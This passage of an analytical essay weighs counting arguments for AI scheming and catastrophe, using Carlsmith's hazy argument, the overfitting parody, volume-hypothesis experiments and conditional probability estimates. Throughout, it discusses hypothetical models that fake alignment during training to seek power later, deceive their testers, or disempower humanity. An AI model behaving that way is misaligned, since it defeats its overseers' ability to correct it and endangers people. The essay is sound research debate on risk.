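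The argument also implies, strangely, that if training selected strongly for simplicity and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions. He adds that if training kept replacing goals with simpler ones, a model with any goal but the simplest couldn't protect it by playing along, so it would have less reason to scheme.

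Belrose and Pope think the known tendencies of neural networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. Carlsmith has questioned whether this kind of reasoning counts against schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the change. We would therefore need to know whether the tendency toward smoothness applies to a network's behavior or to its goals.

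*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues from simplicity, without comparing numbers of schemers. It claims that training can settle on a simpler but less aligned shortcut even if fully aligned behavior is the unique optimum for the training data. This is a reason to expect some kind of misalignment, but the shortcut need not involve scheming.

### The hazy argument

The version that persuades Carlsmith, which he calls the "hazy counting argument", is weaker. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, provided that scheming is a good strategy. The possibility that training selects a schemer therefore deserves substantive weight, unless there is a strong additional reason to think it won't. He describes this argument as unprincipled and informal.

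He explains it with the example of Bob, who has gone out to eat. In the version he gave in reply to Belrose and Pope, the city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability that Bob went to a Chinese one is 91%. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and if every cuisine is equally likely, the probability is 33%. Giving the two approaches equal credence yields 62%.

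The hazy argument needs schemers to have a non-negligible share of the training-induced measure, not most of it. The example can show this if we swap the numbers, so that there are 100 Chinese restaurants and 1,000 Mexican ones. The three probabilities become 9%, 33% and 21%. Chinese restaurants are now a small minority, but it would still be rash to rule them out.

The fact that training could produce a schemer in "lots of ways" doesn't determine how likely it is to produce one. If training has a 1% chance of producing each of 20 schemer goals, the total is 20%, but if each chance is one in a million, the total is 0.002%. Nearly all of these ways also require scheming to be an effective strategy, so if it isn't, they fail together. Still, a hypothesis that many goals could make true is less fragile, because it doesn't depend on training producing one particular goal. Carlsmith wouldn't give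 significant weight to the idea that a model plays along so that the staff who developed it will get raises, since that requires one odd goal.

If we spread probability evenly over kinds of model instead of individual models, the result again depends on how we group them. With one kind of schemer and the three kinds of non-schemer in the gold coin example, schemers get 25% of the probability. If we divide the non-schemers into 100 kinds, schemers get less than 1%.

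Belrose and Pope conclude that the hazy argument applies the principle of indifference to an ill-defined set of "ways", and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They are right that the list of ways doesn't justify a substantial probability, but it doesn't justify a tiny one either. Their figure must therefore rest on their evidence about what training favors, which the essay only sketches. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence of this kind would quickly outweigh any count.

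### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

In online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply a similar argument to today's chatbots. They write that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy acting nice in some situations, and that most of those goals would lead to bad or even unsurvivable results if the AI pursued them hard. The argument covers more than scheming, since an AI could sincerely enjoy playing a friendly character and still want something terrible when it has more options. But it again counts possible goals without accounting for how often training on friendly behavior produces each one.

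Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many possible goals could explain this, including a plan to poison everyone, and perhaps most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. This is a good counterexample to inferring a motive by counting possible motives. It is less reassuring about AI, because we trust the coworker partly from long experience of why people share food. We have no comparable experience with systems much more capable than people, and a schemer would deliberately behave like a system with good motives.

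*counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 essay, compares choosing what to count to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a class of minds can likewise look large or small depending on how we describe the space of minds. In the comments, a defender of counting arguments proposed counting all possible settings of the weights in an enormous language model. The defender argued that some settings would yield a superintelligence, and that only a vanishing fraction of these would be friendly.

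The essay calls this a more reasonable starting point but makes a parallel argument about DNA. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction might produce one with legs. Yet evolution produces legs easily, and nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that produces AI systems that don't kill people just as easily. The essay still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers train AI systems.

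*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assesses scheming without relying on a count, by breaking the path to it into flaws in what developers reward, goals that generalize in unintended ways, and growing capability. It rates that path anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible", depending on what training favors and where developers deploy the model. The hazy argument's conclusion is true only toward the upper end of that range.

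## The comparison with overfitting

Nobody can yet check how often training produces schemers, but we can check how well counts predict a more familiar failure. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but generalizes badly, meaning that it does badly on examples it hasn't seen. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody the strict argument for scheming with an argument about overfitting:

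1. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on unseen examples.
3. In this sense, there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

Before deep learning became common, many researchers expected models with more parameters than training examples to overfit, partly because of this kind of counting argument. Infinitely many complicated curves pass through any ten points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting an eleventh. But large neural networks usually generalize.

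### A hundred million addition problems

Belrose and Pope's example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such problems, and 19,999 possible sums. The training data contained 992 problems. A function that fits them can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly.

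Almost none of the functions that fit the training data give correct sums for unseen problems. If we pick one of these functions at random, each of its answers to an unseen problem has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, so it should get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems right. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of the functions get more than half of them right. The trained networks nevertheless generalized to new problems.

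The count would also lead us to expect, wrongly, that wider networks, which have more units in each layer, do worse on new examples. A wider network can compute more functions, and nearly all of the additional ones generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that wider networks usually do better, and never worse, if developers adjust the training settings to the width.

Real networks can compute functions that overfit, so an inability to do so can't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on a set of held-out examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks got nearly every training example right but less than 53% of the test examples, on a task where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. The poisoned networks were usually close in parameter space to the ones that ordinary training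 found.

### Three functions and eight settings

The parody counts functions, but training adjusts parameters, and counting parameter settings can reverse the majority. Suppose a network has three parameters, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1, and every setting fits the training data. On two unseen examples, the network outputs the value of "a AND b" for the first and "a AND b AND c" for the second, where AND gives 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The correct label for both examples is 0.

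| Labels on the unseen examples | Settings that produce them | Number of settings | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | All those in which a or b is 0 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 and 1 | a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 | 1 | No |

Only one of the three functions generalizes, but six of the eight settings produce it. For the same network and training data, someone who counts functions will therefore predict overfitting, while someone who counts settings will predict generalization.

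The probability that a trained network generalizes need not match either count. If training sets each parameter to 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a and b are both 1 with probability 0.81, so the network generalizes only 19% of the time. If training sets each parameter to 1 with probability 0.1, the network generalizes 99% of the time.

### Guess and check

The volume hypothesis extends the idea to real networks. It is the claim that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that generalize badly. If this is true, gradient descent doesn't need a special tendency to find settings that generalize well, because almost any unbiased method of finding a setting that fits the data would work.

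Researchers can test this with guess and check, which draws parameters at random until a network gets every training example right. By repeating this, they can see what parameter settings that fit the data are usually like. The method is practical only with very little data, because random guesses rarely get many examples right. Someone who labels examples by flipping a coin has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all of them right if there are 16, and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance if there are 32.

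Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* after finding that guess and check was about as accurate as gradient descent on new examples when there was little training data. Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the comparison had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. In one experiment, they used each method to produce 2,000 small networks that had learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the same kind of starting parameters as in the earlier work, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%.

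Those starting parameters were large, which made the networks' outputs extreme. Once a network had every training label right, its score could hardly improve, so gradient descent almost stopped changing the parameters. With standard starting parameters, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and check did about as well as before, because scaling all the parameters in a layer doesn't change which label such a network picks. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by guess and check, which already fit the training images. This almost always made them more accurate on new images.

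The result is evidence against the volume hypothesis, but it is stronger evidence against counting functions. If every function that fit the 16 images were equally likely, the average accuracy on new images would be about 50%. Gradient descent's accuracy was 46 percentage points higher than this. Guess and check's was 33 points higher, and no tendency of gradient descent can explain that gain because guess and check doesn't use gradient descent.

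One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers have spent years finding ways to prevent it, and that nobody has done the same for scheming. Peleg and Hein left out common aids to generalization, such as showing the network altered copies of its training images. Gradient descent still did well, which suggests that much of its success doesn't depend on those aids. But the choice of starting parameters alone made a difference of almost 13 points, which gives the objection some support.

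### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks improved the results of gradient descent but not those of guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and either didn't help gradient descent or made it less accurate too. They caution that more layers might help if there were more data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in simplified networks, either outcome can have the larger share of the volume. These networks multiply several matrices (grids of parameters) to produce a final matrix, in some versions with a nonlinear step between multiplications. The task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, which is feasible only if the matrix has a simple pattern. In a multiplication table, for example, every row is a multiple of the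 first row, so the first row and first column determine all the other entries.

Their first theorem is that as these networks get wider, guess and check does worse, until it has no better chance of generalizing than a random network that ignores the training data. This happens because random parameters in a very wide network produce a final matrix whose entries are almost independent. As with the independently colored ravens, the measurements then give no information about the rest of the matrix. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent generalizes well in at least one such case.

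The second theorem concerns depth, the number of layers d. If the hidden matrix has the multiplication-table pattern, the probability that guess and check fails shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by d. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to a matrix with this pattern, so these simple matrices take up nearly all of the volume.

In the versions without nonlinear steps, adding width or depth doesn't change which final matrices the network can produce. But the volume favors no particular pattern in very wide networks and strongly favors simple ones in very deep networks. Even a perfect count of functions would therefore leave out the volume, which decides the result.

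The result on width assumes a fixed standard for how closely a network must fit the training data, and leaves open whether a stricter standard would make guess and check work. The result on depth also requires rescaling the parameters so that the final matrix keeps the same overall size. Depth helps guess and check in this theorem but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's experiments on images, so neither result gives a general rule about deeper networks.

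### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that earlier experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used many more, and estimated volumes with a technique from molecular physics. They found that the most common networks that fit the data often generalized at least as well as trained ones.

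Guess and check is hopeless for hundreds of examples with ten possible labels, since the probability of guessing 600 such labels correctly is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. Pakman and colleagues instead estimated how many parameter settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. To make this feasible, they used networks whose parameters can only be +1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 parameters and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

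Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, flips a few parameters at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is. It always accepts a move to a combination that seems rarer, but accepts a move to one that seems, say, ten times as common only one time in ten. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate. If the algorithm eventually visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates must correctly reflect how common each one is relative to the others.

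They applied this to three network designs and two image sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each cell in the table gives three test accuracies in percent: the most common accuracy among settings that get every training example right, the average after gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and the average after stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches.

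| Images and network | 30 training examples | 300 training examples | 600 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Clothing, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
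| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

If all functions that fit the data were equally likely, test accuracy would be about 10% regardless of the size of the training set. Randomly chosen parameter settings that fit the data reach about 30% with 30 examples and about 70% with 600. Counting parameter settings is therefore a far better guide than counting functions.

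It is still an imperfect guide to what training produces. With 30 examples, gradient descent on the whole training set beats random settings by an average of 27 percentage points, but this advantage falls to 14 points with 300 examples and 11 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the tendencies of gradient descent matter most when data is scarce, and that the network's design increasingly determines the result as the amount of data grows.

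The gap shrinks partly because both accuracies get closer to 100%. For the base network on digits, random settings make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both use 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both use 600. This ratio rises for all three networks on digits and falls for all three on clothing, so the table doesn't establish that random settings would eventually match gradient descent. These small networks with two-valued parameters are also very different from a language model.

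The results for 30 examples give a reason to doubt that counting parameter settings can rescue the counting argument for scheming, because they show that training can find settings unlike almost all of those that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues found that the number of settings drops rapidly on either side of the most common accuracy. Nearly all the settings of the base network that fit 30 digits therefore have a test accuracy close to 28.5%, yet gradient descent produces networks that average 58.7%.

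### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation, because whether a setting generalizes depends on the correct answers for unseen examples as well as on the network and its training data. In the three-parameter example, only one of the eight settings would generalize if the correct labels were 1 and 1 instead of 0 and 0. The researchers consider volume a consequence of simplicity bias. Many more parameter settings compute simple functions than complicated ones, so a random setting that fits the data will probably generalize if the correct function is simple.

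For example, suppose the correct function has one millionth of the total weight, and each training example rules out half of the remaining weight on incorrect functions. After 27 examples, the incorrect functions together have less than a hundredth of the correct function's weight, so the correct function has over 99% of what is left. If all functions have equal weight instead, the examples provide no information about unseen problems.

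Belrose and Pope also parody simplicity arguments. A network that overfits could output the same answer to every unseen problem, which seems simpler than adding correctly, so we might expect training to prefer it. This parody is weaker than the one about counting. Such a network would also have to either store the answers to the 992 training problems, which takes about 14,000 bits, or contain a procedure for adding and a way to recognize those problems. A program that just adds is much shorter, so the parody's premise is false when simplicity is measured by program length. Its false conclusion therefore doesn't discredit simplicity arguments for scheming.

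### The volume around one network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose measure volume with a method that works for larger networks. They measure how far a trained network's parameters can move in many random directions before its output probabilities change by more than a small amount. From these distances, they estimate the probability that random starting parameters would land in the region around the network where its behavior stays nearly the same.

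For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The region surrounds only one network, and others elsewhere might behave similarly. But the number illustrates how little we learn about training from knowing that a kind of network is rare among random ones. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* gave illustrative odds of 1 to 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, but thought training might raise the chance to about half. The commenter thought almost all the work lies in figuring out how training changes the odds.

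Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, each with 3.4 million parameters. The region around the poisoned network ended up smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had been larger for much of training. It became smaller only around the time that error scores on the images the poisoned network was rewarded for failing diverged sharply from those on a separate set used to check generalization. They call their results "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis, but don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also think the strongest version of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks. In that version, the chance that training produces a particular parameter setting is exactly proportional to the setting's prior weight and how well it fits the data.

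### What the parody refutes

The parody is a counterexample to the inference from "most functions that do well in training have this property" to "training will probably produce a network with this property". In the case of addition, the premise is true by an enormous margin, but the conclusion is false. Anyone who predicts scheming from a count of functions therefore needs another reason to think the count predicts what training will produce.

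The overfitting parody doesn't refute an argument whose premise is that schemers have most of the training-induced measure. The matching premise for the parody would be that training usually produces networks that overfit. That premise is false, so the rewritten parody isn't a counterexample. The success of networks at addition doesn't support the premise about schemers either. The strength of any argument from the training-induced measure depends on the evidence about what training produces.

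Belrose and Pope also apply the parody to Carlsmith's hazy argument. They reply that deep learning must be strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. There is good evidence for such a bias in ordinary use. One commenter points out that language models taught to follow instructions with English examples also follow instructions in other languages.

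But this evidence is of limited use for scheming, because a network that overfits gives wrong answers on a test, whereas a schemer would give right answers to serve its plan. A high test score is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but hardly distinguishes a schemer from a model with the intended goal. To distinguish them, we would need evidence about how models behave when they believe they could gain power, or about the computations inside them.

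### Turner and Hubinger

Turner drew the more optimistic conclusion in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay based on a memo he wrote after being inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's. He argues that prominent counting arguments provide "~0 evidence" that scaling up language models and lightly training them on human feedback will produce schemers. A sound version would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming. This is much harder than counting functions, because it requires knowing how many ways a network can implement each kind of behavior. Turner applies the criticism to his own power-seeking theorems too, describing himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

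Hubinger also rejects counting functions but thinks other kinds of counting are still valid. His example is a set of points that lie on a line. Many programs implement the same line, since any amount of useless code can be added to the shortest one. He therefore rejects the argument that we should expect memorization because there is only one way to implement a line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

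For example, suppose a program has 100 bits. If drawing the line takes 20, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs draw it. If memorizing the points takes 60 bits and the other 40 determine what happens elsewhere, only 2⁴⁰ programs memorize them. About a trillion times as many programs draw the line as memorize the points. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization, and the parody gives no reason to reject such a count when it favors schemers. Another commenter, citing Hubinger, added that the argument for scheming would be much weaker if networks didn't generalize, because it assumes that training favors simple programs.

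Turner was unpersuaded, and wrote in a note added to the essay that Hubinger couldn't have been counting parameter settings, since both men agreed that nobody understands the parameter space well enough. If Hubinger had been weighting programs by their length, Turner considered that even less relevant than counting functions, which at least have something to do with neural networks. A coauthor of Hubinger's replied that he didn't recall thinking seriously about counting functions.

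Hubinger is right that the parody doesn't affect counts of programs or parameter settings, but, as Turner points out, this doesn't supply the missing measurements.

Turner goes further and says that the probability of scheming "plummets substantially" without the counting argument. As a commenter observed, this is true only for someone whose estimate relied on that argument. Other readers asked where his low starting probability came from. One agreed that scheming was unlikely in the case Turner described but put the probability at 5%, whereas Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1%.

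That case is also narrow, because Turner excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous and says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy. When a commenter described training a system for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency". Carlsmith's 25% estimate is for models trained on long, real-world tasks. Those models are closer to the system the commenter described than to a language model given a light round of feedback.

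Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what share of starting parameters leads to a given behavior after training, rather than the volume around a finished network. This share is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior, so it would bear more directly on the disagreement. To estimate it for scheming, researchers would first need a way to recognize scheming in a network that behaves well. The poisoned classifier offers a small reason for optimism, because the region around it was smaller than the region around the ordinary classifier even when Scherlis and Belrose measured it using only training images, on which the two behaved alike.

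## Joining premises that use different senses of "most"

Predictions of catastrophe usually join several of these arguments: an AI could have almost any goal, power is useful for almost any goal, and even a goal close to human values could ruin the future, so we should expect catastrophe by default. Each premise can be true in some sense of "most" without the conclusion following.

### The cumulative case

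Gallow reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as arguing from orthogonality and instrumental convergence that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Bostrom adds that the first superintelligence could get far enough ahead of everyone else to control what happens next. He concludes that it "may" shape the future of life from Earth, "could easily" have final goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. This could lead to human extinction, because people are made of useful resources and depend on many more. Fragility is relevant to the objection that developers would give the AI good goals. Bostrom answers that a goal can sound good even if the solution that best satisfies it is terrible.

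In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) maps the argument with a stronger premise than Bostrom's, that all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many resources as possible, whatever their final goals. If that were true, we wouldn't need to know which goals are common. Bostrom's thesis covers only "a wide range" of goals, so the prediction that an AI will seek resources depends on whether its goal is in that range.

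A recent version is *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It states that staying operational helps with "almost any goal", that gaining control helps with a "wide variety" of goals, and that "most possible goals" would be very bad for us. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response. In addition to the range of possible goals, they cite training, which they argue will instill unpredictable proxies, much as evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food instead of a desire for good nutrition.

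| Claim | What it ranges over | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Possible agents | Delivers the modal reading |
| Convergence | Goals and situations | Delivers variety informally, and a share of goals in theorems that assume a distribution |
| Fragility | Near-miss goals | Delivers the existential reading, and "almost all" only for particular kinds of error |
| Catastrophe by default | AIs that developers build | Requires the measure reading, with weights that reflect training |

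### Adding up majorities

Suppose A is shutdown, B is staying on to run a hospital, and C is staying on to take over the power grid. Four of the six rankings favor staying on, and four favor something other than running the hospital. But only the two rankings with C first do both, so the other four, a majority, favor something other than taking over the grid. All three majority claims are true, but no single ranking satisfies all of them.

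In general, if a share p of goals has one property and a share q has another, the exceptions add up to at most (1 − p) + (1 − q). The share with both properties is therefore at least

p + q − 1

If two premises each hold for 2/3 of goals, they are guaranteed to hold together for only 1/3. If three premises each hold for 90% of goals, all three hold together for at least 70%. The overlap can be larger. It is 72.9% if the three properties are independent, and 90% if the same goals are exceptions to every premise. For three equally strong premises to guarantee a majority, each must hold for more than five sixths of the goals.

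Combining premises loses much less when exceptions are very rare. If each of 100 premises fails for at most one goal in 10,000, all 100 hold for at least 99% of goals. Countably many "almost all" claims under the same measure combine with no loss, because their sets of exceptions each have weight zero and so have a total weight of zero. The same is true of generic claims, by the definition of a comeager set.

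Neither rule extends to uncountably many claims. For any particular number, almost all goals assign shutdown a different value. But every goal assigns shutdown some value, so no goal satisfies all of these claims. Similarly, a proof that almost all goals favor power in each of a continuum of situations doesn't show that any goal favors it in all of them.

| One premise | Another premise | What must be true of goals |
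|---|---|---|
| Share p | Share q, same measure | At least p + q − 1 have both properties |
| Almost all | Share q, same measure | A share q have both |
| Almost all | Almost all, same measure | Almost all have both |
| Generic | Generic | Having both is generic |
| Almost all by volume | Generic | Perhaps none have both |
| Share p | Share q, different measure | Perhaps none have both |
| At least one goal | Almost all | Perhaps none have both |

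The Liouville numbers are comeager but have zero length, which shows why a premise about volume can't be safely combined with one about genericity. This conflict can't arise with finitely many options and outcomes, but two measures can still disagree. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, 99.9% of goals by volume favor staying on, while under the skewed distribution described earlier, about 90% favor shutdown. If one premise used the first figure and the next used the second, each would be about a large majority of goals, but no goal would be in both majorities.

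### Adding a possibility to a majority

If an AI could have any goal and most goals are dangerous, then an AI could have a dangerous goal. To conclude that it probably will, we also need a premise about how it gets its goal. Similarly, a locksmith could cut any of a million keys, and almost none of them would open your front door. This shows that the locksmith could cut you a useless key, but not that the locksmith probably will.

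In the abstract of his 2012 paper, Bostrom claims only that his two theses together help us understand the "possible range of behavior" of superintelligent agents and point to some potential dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in the online material for their book, moving from what an AI "could in principle" pursue to the claim that AIs built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. This claim is about training, which is the right subject, but the goals could vary enormously and nearly all still be harmless. They also stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", because a superintelligence that cares deeply about people isn't impossible.

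Tarsney describes an argument with a weaker conclusion. Its premises are that most goals favor seeking power, that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, and that it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has worked. He thinks these premises at least suggest that we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new AI won't seek power. This conclusion requires only that we can't show that power-seeking goals have a tiny share of the training-induced measure, not that they have a majority.

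The argument then needs a further premise about harm, which Tarsney says people could defend in three ways: losing power might itself be a catastrophe, the AI might use its power for a catastrophic final goal, or its best way to gain power might be to kill or enslave people. If losing power is itself a catastrophe, the argument doesn't need any claim about how pursuing most final goals would affect the world.

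### Shares of different things

The p + q − 1 rule also assumes that both shares are of the same thing. Suppose there are ten possible goals, nine of them dangerous, and 1,000 networks that do well in training, 700 of which have the safe goal. Testing then catches 200 of the 300 dangerous networks, and developers deploy the remaining 800 networks.

| What we count | Total | Dangerous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
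| Goals | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Parameter settings | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Deployed systems | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |

If we add the premise that 90% of deployed systems are capable enough to take over, then between 2.5% and 12.5% of deployed systems are both dangerous and capable. If we treated both 90% figures as shares of deployed systems, we would wrongly conclude that at least 80% are.

To get from goals to networks, we need a map g that gives the goal g(θ) of a network with parameters θ. The weight of the dangerous goals D is then the weight of all the networks that have one:

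μ({θ : g(θ) is in D})

Such a map exists only if every network has exactly one goal. If some networks have no goal, or pursue different things in different contexts, we have to decide how to classify them before we can calculate a share. We also need a map from an agent's goals to its behavior, as Thorstad's bank robbery example illustrates.

MIRI argues similarly when it adds that most possible states of the world an AI could pursue would be incompatible with human life. That is plausible, but it is a claim about states, and the same state can be best under many different goals. Most ways to arrange the contents of a kitchen would be useless to a cook, yet nearly every cook wants one of the few useful arrangements. MIRI's argument that training will produce the wrong goals is meant to connect the claim about states to a claim about goals, so the prediction depends much more on that argument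 than on the number of lethal states.

### Carlsmith's conditional probabilities

Another approach is to drop "most" and give each premise a probability. The research group AI Impacts does this informally in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*. It judges that each of three premises has "substantial probability", so the conclusion appears to have "non-negligible probability". This doesn't follow without a further assumption. Three premises with a probability of 60% each may have no chance of all being true, just as three majorities can have no member in common.

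Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids the problem by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones. The probability that all six are true is then exactly

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

where the bar means "given". The table compares his original estimates with those that a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave when they reviewed the report in 2023.

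| Premise (by 2070, given the premises above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It is feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
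| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

All the premises are about the actual future, so we don't need to convert shares of goals into shares of networks. The format also allows the premises to depend on each other. Suppose alignment has a 40% chance of being hard, and high-impact power-seeking has a 65% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it isn't. The chance that alignment is hard and such power-seeking occurs is 40% × 65%, or 26%. The overall chance of such power-seeking is 32%, and multiplying 40% by that figure would wrongly give about 13%. Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises without the conditions. This doesn't matter when he asks whether the premises are true, but we couldn't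 simply multiply the probabilities of his versions.

Another advantage is that readers can see where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of about 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, but gave the last three about 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected alignment to be harder than he did but were far more optimistic about what happens after deployment. Their direct estimate for all six premises was 1%, five times the product in the table. Combined answers from many people needn't multiply exactly, but a gap this large is a reason not to take either figure too literally.

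### What the estimates depend on

The multiplication is exact, but the numbers are personal judgments. "Most goals" no longer appears in any premise, and instrumental convergence becomes one of several reasons for the estimates about alignment and power-seeking. Orthogonality has an even smaller role. Carlsmith mentions it in a footnote and cautions that it concerns only what is possible in principle.

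He bases his 40% for the difficulty of alignment on several considerations. He expects proxies and the opacity of trained systems to cause problems, but he thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He is unsure how often systems will deceive their testers. These are judgments about the training-induced measure and about how developers will respond to what they see. The format shows where these judgments enter the argument, but they remain just as hard to make.

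Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable. The product ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high inputs, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his central estimate to more than 10%.

The number of premises can also affect the result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people who won't give individual stages high probabilities can make anything look improbable. Someone who never goes above 90% can give six stages a joint probability of at most 53%, and twenty stages at most 12%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low. He uses three stages, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives a joint probability of about 77%.

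However, the difference comes mainly from Carlsmith and Soares disagreeing about the premises themselves, not from the number of stages. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check for bias, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent. He adds that using fewer premises can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to be true.

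A product of this kind is also only a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the missing cases a separate term. If E is a permanent existential outcome and C is a specified AI catastrophe, then

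P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

People could, for instance, lose control of their future gradually, without any single catastrophe. An estimate for a chain of premises that goes through C omits that possibility, even if each step is carefully conditioned on the ones before it.
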